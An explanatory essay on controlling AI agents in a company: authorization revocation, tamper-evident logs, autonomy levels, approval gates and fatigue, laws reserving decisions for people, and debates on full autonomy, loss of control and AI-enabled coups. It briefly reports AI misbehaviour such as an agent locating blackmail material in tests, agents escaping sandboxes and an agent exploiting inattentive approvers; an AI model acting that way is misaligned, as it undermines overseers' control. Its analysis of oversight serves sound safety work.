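Actions that an AI assistant has already queued can still go ahead after its authority is revoked. Suppose the software approves a payment at 4:55pm and queues it for the evening, and an administrator revokes the assistant's authority at 5:10pm. If the program that processes the queue does not recheck the assistant's authority, the payment still goes out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number.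 If the payment carries version 41 and the revocation has moved the current version to 42, the program rejects the payment. Shajari has tested this method only in a simulated trading system, and the method cannot recall a payment that has already reached the bank.

### Logs that can settle a dispute

If the assistant sends a customer an email that discloses an employee's illness, a log that records only "email sent" would not help an investigator much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what the investigator has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

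Context can change how a reviewer judges an action. The software might have blocked a first version of the email before the assistant reworded it and a manager approved the second version. If the log omitted the blocked attempt, it would show a normal message with a normal approval.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a company requires a manager's consent for payments above $1,000 but its log omits consent, it cannot use the log to check compliance, however many other entries the log contains.

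An intruder who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence from its log. Nian and colleagues grade log protection from 0, where anyone with access can change entries unnoticed, to 3, where digital signatures let outsiders verify them. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash is a short number that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. The hash for entry eᵢ is hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so it also depends on every earlier entry. If someone alters an old payment record, the stored hashes no longer match from that record onward. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the company should keep a recent hash somewhere else.

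In tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is little compared with the time a model takes to answer. Storage and privacy are bigger problems. A complete log may contain the same salaries and medical details that the company is trying to protect, so it needs its own access limits. A signature can show whose key authorised a task, but not that the key's owner intended every step the agent took.

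### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers attacks on agents and risks from agents' own behaviour, including those that arise through connected systems (NCSC-NZ, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*). The agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

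The 400-person company could follow this by letting its assistant draft mail for some months before letting it make payments. But good drafts would reveal little about how the assistant handles payments, so the company would still have to test the payment rules separately.

Researchers, officials and AI developers who met in Singapore that same month drew up ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, which the group found to be one of the clearest areas of agreement among governments. Agent developers should limit permissions to the current task, the organisations that use agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud companies should provide isolated environments. The group found less agreement on how to manage many agents working together, which researchers are still studying.

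The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity. In a 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre identified gaps in authentication and in reliable proof of who authorised an action, and called for logs that agents cannot alter. Surapani and colleagues found that as of August 2026 no standard or combination of standards covered identity, delegation, checks on each action and logging together, so a company that wants all four has to assemble them itself.

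The joint guidance and the Singapore principles are advisory, while the European Union's AI Act is binding. Its rules for high-risk systems require automatic logs and human oversight but leave the technical design to providers. Some agents used in employment decisions may fall under those rules, though an agent that only pays invoices probably would not.

### What the controls cost

Strict checks sometimes refuse legitimate work. Suppose the office assistant makes 500 tool calls each working day, and its checks wrongly refuse 1% of them. In a month with 21 working days, staff would deal with about 105 mistaken refusals. They would probably learn to treat refusals as software faults, and might override one that had blocked a real attack.

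People also tire of permission requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. Many of those may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove that users stopped reading them. But narrower permissions produce more requests, and someone who wants to finish a job may grant broad access to avoid them.

Employees can also bypass the controls. If registering an agent takes three weeks, someone may connect an unapproved one with her own password, leaving the company with no limits on what the agent can do and no log of what it did. Surapani and colleagues argue that the approved route must be easier than the unapproved one. They also want researchers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks stopped.

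For the office assistant, a daily payment limit and a list of approved accounts would each sharply reduce the possible loss while rarely interrupting anyone. Restricting which mail it may read would be much more disruptive, because answering strangers is a large part of its job.

### Harm within the rules

An access check can enforce only the rules someone has written. The assistant is allowed to email employees, so the software will deliver a message that humiliates one of them. It is also allowed to ask suppliers for documents, so it can delay an invoice by asking for another one. If it persuades an administrator to connect it to the payroll system, the check will allow the change because the administrator is authorized to make it.

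Companies face the same difficulty with people, but as Shajari points out, employees often refrain from things they are formally allowed to do, out of professional judgement or fear for their careers. Rules can replace some of this restraint, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments. But enforcing a rule against unkind or misleading messages would require judging what the messages mean, probably with another model, which would bring back the uncertainty that outside checks were supposed to remove.

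Checks also cover only the actions that pass through them. An assistant that can run any code may be able to send data over the internet without using the mail tool, unless a sandbox blocks the connection. Such isolation can fail, as it did before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Finally, whoever controls the software can change the rules. The warrant requirement in the Malian surveillance platform was a check outside the model that wrote the dossiers, and the consultant had it removed. The company can make such changes harder by giving one person control of the assistant and another control of its limits. That would not protect employees if the company's directors decided to have the assistant search everyone's mail, because the software would treat every search as authorised.

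## Limits on what may be delegated, and whether they will hold

A company can restrict an AI assistant's access or its autonomy, which is how much it decides without a person. An assistant that can open only the telephone directory but answers every question unsupervised has little access and a lot of autonomy. An assistant that can use the company's bank account but needs a person's consent before each payment has much more access and much less autonomy.

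In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) agree with Stein that an agent's autonomy depends on how people set it up, not only on its capability.

The two restrictions fail in different ways. A company that removes the payment tool prevents every wrongful payment, but then has to pay its suppliers some other way. If it keeps the tool and requires consent, its suppliers get paid, but the safeguard depends on how carefully someone checks each payment before consenting.

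### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The scheme adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, each defined by the user's role. The levels might apply to the supplier's $1,840 invoice as follows.

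| Level | User's role | How the company pays the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the work and asks the assistant for help, such as finding the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the assistant divide the steps, and she can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, and asks for her views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant prepares the payment and needs her only for consent or a missing password |
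| 5 | Observer | The assistant pays, and she can only read the log or shut it down |

At Level 5, the employee can correct the assistant only by stopping everything, which is stricter than "fully autonomous" may suggest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

Level 4 covers a wide range. It includes an assistant that asks for approval before every payment. It also includes one that asks only about payments above $5,000, and so may make smaller payments all day without anyone approving them. A company therefore needs to know what its assistant asks about and how often, as well as its level.

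Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a payment tool would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. To set this level, testers would first run the agent alone, then increase the user's involvement until the agent passed a chosen success rate.

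This test works for an agent that cannot proceed without consent, because such an agent would fail when run alone. But the test could mislead testers about an incompetent agent. If an agent never stops to ask but succeeds only with a person's help, it would receive a low level even though nothing in its design restrains it.

Feng and colleagues also criticise developers' safety policies for focusing on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that needs a user to click once to approve its work has not completed the task alone, but the risk is about the same if users readily approve.

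### Least autonomy across several agents

Parisel argues that least privilege is not enough for AI agents, because they can combine, approve and amplify one another's permissions. He proposes adding a rule of "least autonomy", which has three conditions.

- No agent's effective autonomy may span too much of the organisation. The company sets a maximum for the weighted distance between any two resources that the agent can affect, directly or through other agents.
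- The company must explicitly authorise every strong influence of one agent on another.
- No agents may be able to defeat a separation the company wants to keep. If one agent approves access to a file and another would open it, for example, neither may be able to influence the other.

In Parisel's worked example, an agent writes audit evidence and reads legal records. These resources belong to different top-level divisions, so their starting distance is 1/2, and a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75 raises it to 0.875. The maximum distance allowed in the example is 0.5, so the agent fails the first condition even though it influences no other agent.

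Parisel uses "autonomy" to mean how far an agent's actions extend, so this agent would still score 0.875 if it needed a manager's consent for every step. His rule therefore limits access, and a company that followed it would still have to decide when its agents should ask a person.

### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate requires an agent to get a person's consent before it acts. The software around the model holds the request, shows it to someone and runs the tool only if that person agrees.

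Feng and colleagues raise two problems with this. An agent may not recognise which actions are serious enough to need consent, and users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever it proposes. An agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit that inattention to get riskier actions approved over time. The company can solve the first problem for payments with code that requires consent for every payment to a new account, whatever the model's output, but people may still approve requests without reading them.

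The best evidence on whether people read requests comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default asks before it runs commands or changes files. Its users approved 93% of requests, the figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that so many prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

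Careful and careless users could both produce the 93% approval rate. Users would approve 93% of requests if 7% deserved refusal and they checked every one. They would also approve 93% if 14% deserved refusal and they checked only half, refusing the bad ones they saw. In the second case, about one approval in 13 would be a mistake. A company could find out which case applies by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff ought to refuse, and counting how often they approve it.

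Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits change. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

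Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but some interruptions are not safety checks. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

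Watching an agent work suits programming, because a programmer can usually test the code and restore an earlier version. It suits email and payments less well. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting email but could not stop it from her phone.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). A Claude model made these judgements from individual calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

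If few actions are irreversible, few interruptions would be necessary. Suppose the office assistant makes 500 tool calls a day and a manager needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take her more than four hours. If 0.8% were irreversible, she could check just those four in two minutes. An assistant that sends mail would take more irreversible actions, but checking even 40 would take her only 20 minutes.

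Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the arithmetic supports its argument. However, the arithmetic does not support dropping approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

A second AI system can also replace the human approver, as in Claude Code's "auto mode", where another model reviews the riskier actions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement on no review, but arguably worse than a person carefully checking every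 action.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, however accurate the software is. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way.

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may leave a decision entirely to automation only if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes it necessary or the law authorises it. The organisation must then protect the person's rights, which may include letting them ask for a human to intervene.

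If the office assistant ranks employees for redundancy and a manager signs the list without reading it, her signature would probably not take the decision outside Article 22. European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to an earlier step. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when granting or refusing a loan.

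The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that they would loosen what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop the proposed changes. The United Kingdom has replaced its version of the article with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

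California has a narrower rule for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

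The reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data the system used. If the office assistant has matched a hostile survey reply to the wrong employee, a reviewer who compares that reply with the same staff file could easily repeat the mistake. She would be more likely to discover the error by interviewing the employee's colleagues, which the law permits but does not require.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase "primarily relies", which the statute does not define. An employer could claim that a manager made the decision and merely consulted the software. As a partial safeguard, once someone shows that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the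 state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new act does not cover hiring, so it does not stop an AI system from rejecting a job applicant with no person involved.

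California has also reserved some professional work for people. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that, under another of the new laws, lawyers may no longer hand core work entirely to AI.

Other states limit what an AI system can hold in its own name. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI systems from legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as company directors.

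Under such laws, any money an AI system spends lawfully belongs to a person or organisation that a court can hold responsible. These laws restrict the office assistant very little, because it already spends the company's money. The law professor Shawn Bayern has also described a possible way around them. He argues that under some American company statutes, a person could set up a limited liability company, put it under the control of software and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members.

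### The argument against fully autonomous agents

These laws reserve particular decisions or rights for people. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue for a general limit, based on four premises, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025).

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code.
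2. Risks to people rise as they give up control. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports against 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. They found, for example, that one error can lead to others over several steps, and that actions which seem safe separately can be harmful together.
3. At the highest level, people may lose the ability to intervene. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which functions exist and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. An agent that creates its own code might get around such limits.
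4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and partly autonomous systems offer a better balance.

They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents and should keep working on ways for people to oversee and override the others.

One difficulty is what "fully autonomous" covers. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which would seem to put it at the highest level, but by default it asks for consent before each command, which puts it at level 4 at most on Feng and colleagues' scale. Mitchell and colleagues also define fully autonomous agents as those that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Few people would object to a ban that covers only agents that can escape their constraints. A ban on every agent that writes and runs code would be far more controversial, because programmers already use such agents every day.

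The second premise is based on a review of what people have written about agents, not on measurements of harm. Anthropic's study of tool calls allows a rough comparison, because Claude rated the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An agent with sensitive access can therefore be riskier than a much more autonomous one. These ratings don't refute the premise, since an agent that retrieved medical records with less supervision would probably be riskier still, but a limit on autonomy alone would miss much of the danger.

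Feng and colleagues question the fourth premise. They accept that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they suggest that developers might justify such an agent in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

The first exception depends on the environment staying closed, and OpenAI's did not stay closed in July 2026. The second is hard to establish because a user who cannot understand the work cannot tell whether the agent is right to proceed without her. Researchers could test the second exception on problems whose answers become known later, by comparing the agent's results with and without a person's help.

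Other critics defend full autonomy because they expect artificial general intelligence to require it, and believe such a system could help solve problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over that kind of system.

Their argument is strongest for agents that have wide access and can take irreversible actions. It also assumes that the people in charge of partly autonomous agents actually exercise control. If a manager approves every request without reading it, her company takes much the same risk as one that lets its agent run alone.

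### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes building powerful AI systems that are not agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would use them to answer questions and report how uncertain each answer was.

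Suppose someone asks such a system whether a payment is fraudulent. It gives a 70% probability to the theory that the supplier is genuine, under which the chance of fraud is 1%, and a 30% probability to the theory that someone has hacked the supplier's mailbox, under which the chance is 40%. Its answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%. A system that considered only the likelier theory would answer 1%.

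Bengio and colleagues suggest using these estimates as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. This would give the company an approver that does not tire and has no goals of its own.

Such a system could be difficult to keep non-agentic, because its owner might connect it to tools and repeatedly ask which action would best achieve some aim. The combination would be an agent even if the system itself had no goals. People would also act on its answers, so an error could still do harm. The paper sets out a research plan and does not report a finished system. Even a successful system would have to compete with agents that complete the work themselves, which many companies want to buy.

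### The case that people can withhold power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a highly capable AI system need not become powerful. They define power as the system's ability to change its environment, which people can withhold. They recommend methods engineers already use for other dangerous technology, such as monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege.

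Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. In one of their examples, Uber and Cruise gave up developing their own robotaxis after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had been more cautious, expanded.

Some of Anthropic's data support them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' choices mattered as well as the models' capability. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic believes its models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

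The same study shows how quickly people relax controls that seem unnecessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less may have been sensible, but it means the limits depended on how much the staff trusted the agent.

An organisation that grants access also has the strongest incentive to keep controls when it bears the harm from mistakes itself. A company that loses $200,000 to false invoices will probably tighten its payment rules. If its assistant discloses employees' medical histories, the employees suffer most of the harm, and the company may decide that stricter controls are not worth the expense. Liability law can strengthen the company's incentive, but only if employees can discover what happened and prove that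 the company was at fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if organisations narrowed their agents' permissions after incidents and kept them narrow as models improved, or if companies with strict controls kept their customers. It would be weakened if customers consistently moved to products that required approval less often, even after serious failures.

### The case that economic pressure will wear limits down

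Stix and colleagues, whose framework asks organisations to limit affordances and permissions, are much less confident that organisations will do so without intervention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could obtain, the means to cause a severe loss of control. They argue that society becomes increasingly likely to reach this state as economic and strategic pressures lead organisations to deploy more capable systems with wider access.

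The office assistant shows how this could happen without anyone making a reckless decision. The company first lets it draft payments, then lets it send small ones because the drafts were good. A competitor automates all its payments and cuts its prices, so the company raises the limit on what the assistant can send. After a few years, nobody on staff remembers how to pay suppliers by hand. If thousands of companies, banks and public agencies do the same, a fault in one widely used model could affect all of them at once.

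In the state of vulnerability, disaster requires only a catalyst, which Stix and colleagues say could be a malfunction or a system whose goals conflict with people's. If the chance of a catalyst were 2% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A long period without disaster would therefore not prove that the arrangement was safe. If society reaches this state, Stix and colleagues recommend monitoring, control measures and emergency plans to hold off disaster indefinitely.

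A weakness in their argument is that pressure can also work in the other direction. Insurers may refuse to cover an agent with unlimited access, and the developers of the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 paused some of their work. Those pauses were short, though, and the developers chose when to end them.

The growth in action tools that Stein found fits the Playbook's prediction, but a wide permission behind a reliable approval gate is much less worrying than one without a gate. Tracking the same organisations over several years would give better evidence, because it would show whether they ever withdraw permissions and whether they remove approval gates when competitors do. Organisations could also switch off their agents for a day to see whether staff can still do the work. If most could not, the Playbook's concern would be much harder to dismiss.

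### The worry that restricted access concentrates power

Limits on who may use an AI system can create a different danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn that advanced AI could help a small group seize a country. Leaders of past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work, that protection would disappear.

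Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group might gain control of AI systems. A head of state could deploy systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then trust. The leaders of an AI company or government could have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's.

Access controls can make it more likely that a small group has exclusive access to powerful capabilities. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This keeps the abilities from criminals but also gives the testers an advantage. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions, checking systems for hidden loyalties, and adopting rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup.

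No coup of this kind has happened, and one would be difficult unless armed forces had already handed much of their work to AI. Wider access has also harmed people, as the Claude Code extortion campaign showed. But people can share control of a dangerous capability without everyone being able to use it. At the 400-person company, a staff representative could hold one of two keys needed to search everyone's mail. The directors would then need her consent, but she could not run a search by herself.

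The severity of this danger depends partly on how far the best internal systems are ahead of those available to others. If competitors match each restricted model within a few months, a group with exclusive access has little time to exploit it. A long lead, combined with no outside check on how insiders use the model, would support Forethought's concern. So would the discovery of a hidden loyalty in a system people already relied on.

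### The case for agents loyal to their users

Most people will never control a frontier model, but they may soon rely on agents to shop, search and negotiate for them. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that users should control those agents. They expect more surveillance and greater difficulty in switching to a competitor if the companies that dominate search and online shopping control the agents instead. They call for public access to capable models and computing power, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents.

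*Amazon v. Perplexity* is an early dispute over this issue. If Amazon could exclude every shopping agent except its own, its customers would have to use an agent whose developer profits from what they buy. The Ninth Circuit's decision makes it harder for now for Amazon to exclude other agents, at least those that work through the user's computer. But Perplexity has commercial interests too, so an agent from an independent developer may not act in its user's interest.

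Loyalty to users has limits too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was serving its user when it found a file for blackmail in Lynch and colleagues' tests. At work, an agent may also have a principal other than its user. An employee may want the office assistant to keep her questions about sick pay private, while the company that owns the assistant may want to see them. A duty of loyalty would have to state whether the user or the principal comes first, and what neither may ask the agent to do.

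Researchers could test whether platforms' agents serve users less well than independent ones by giving both the same shopping list and budget, then comparing prices, quality and how often each agent favours products that earn its developer money. The case for new regulation would be weaker if the platform's agent did as well as the independent one, and much stronger if it cost users more and they could not take their data and preferences elsewhere.
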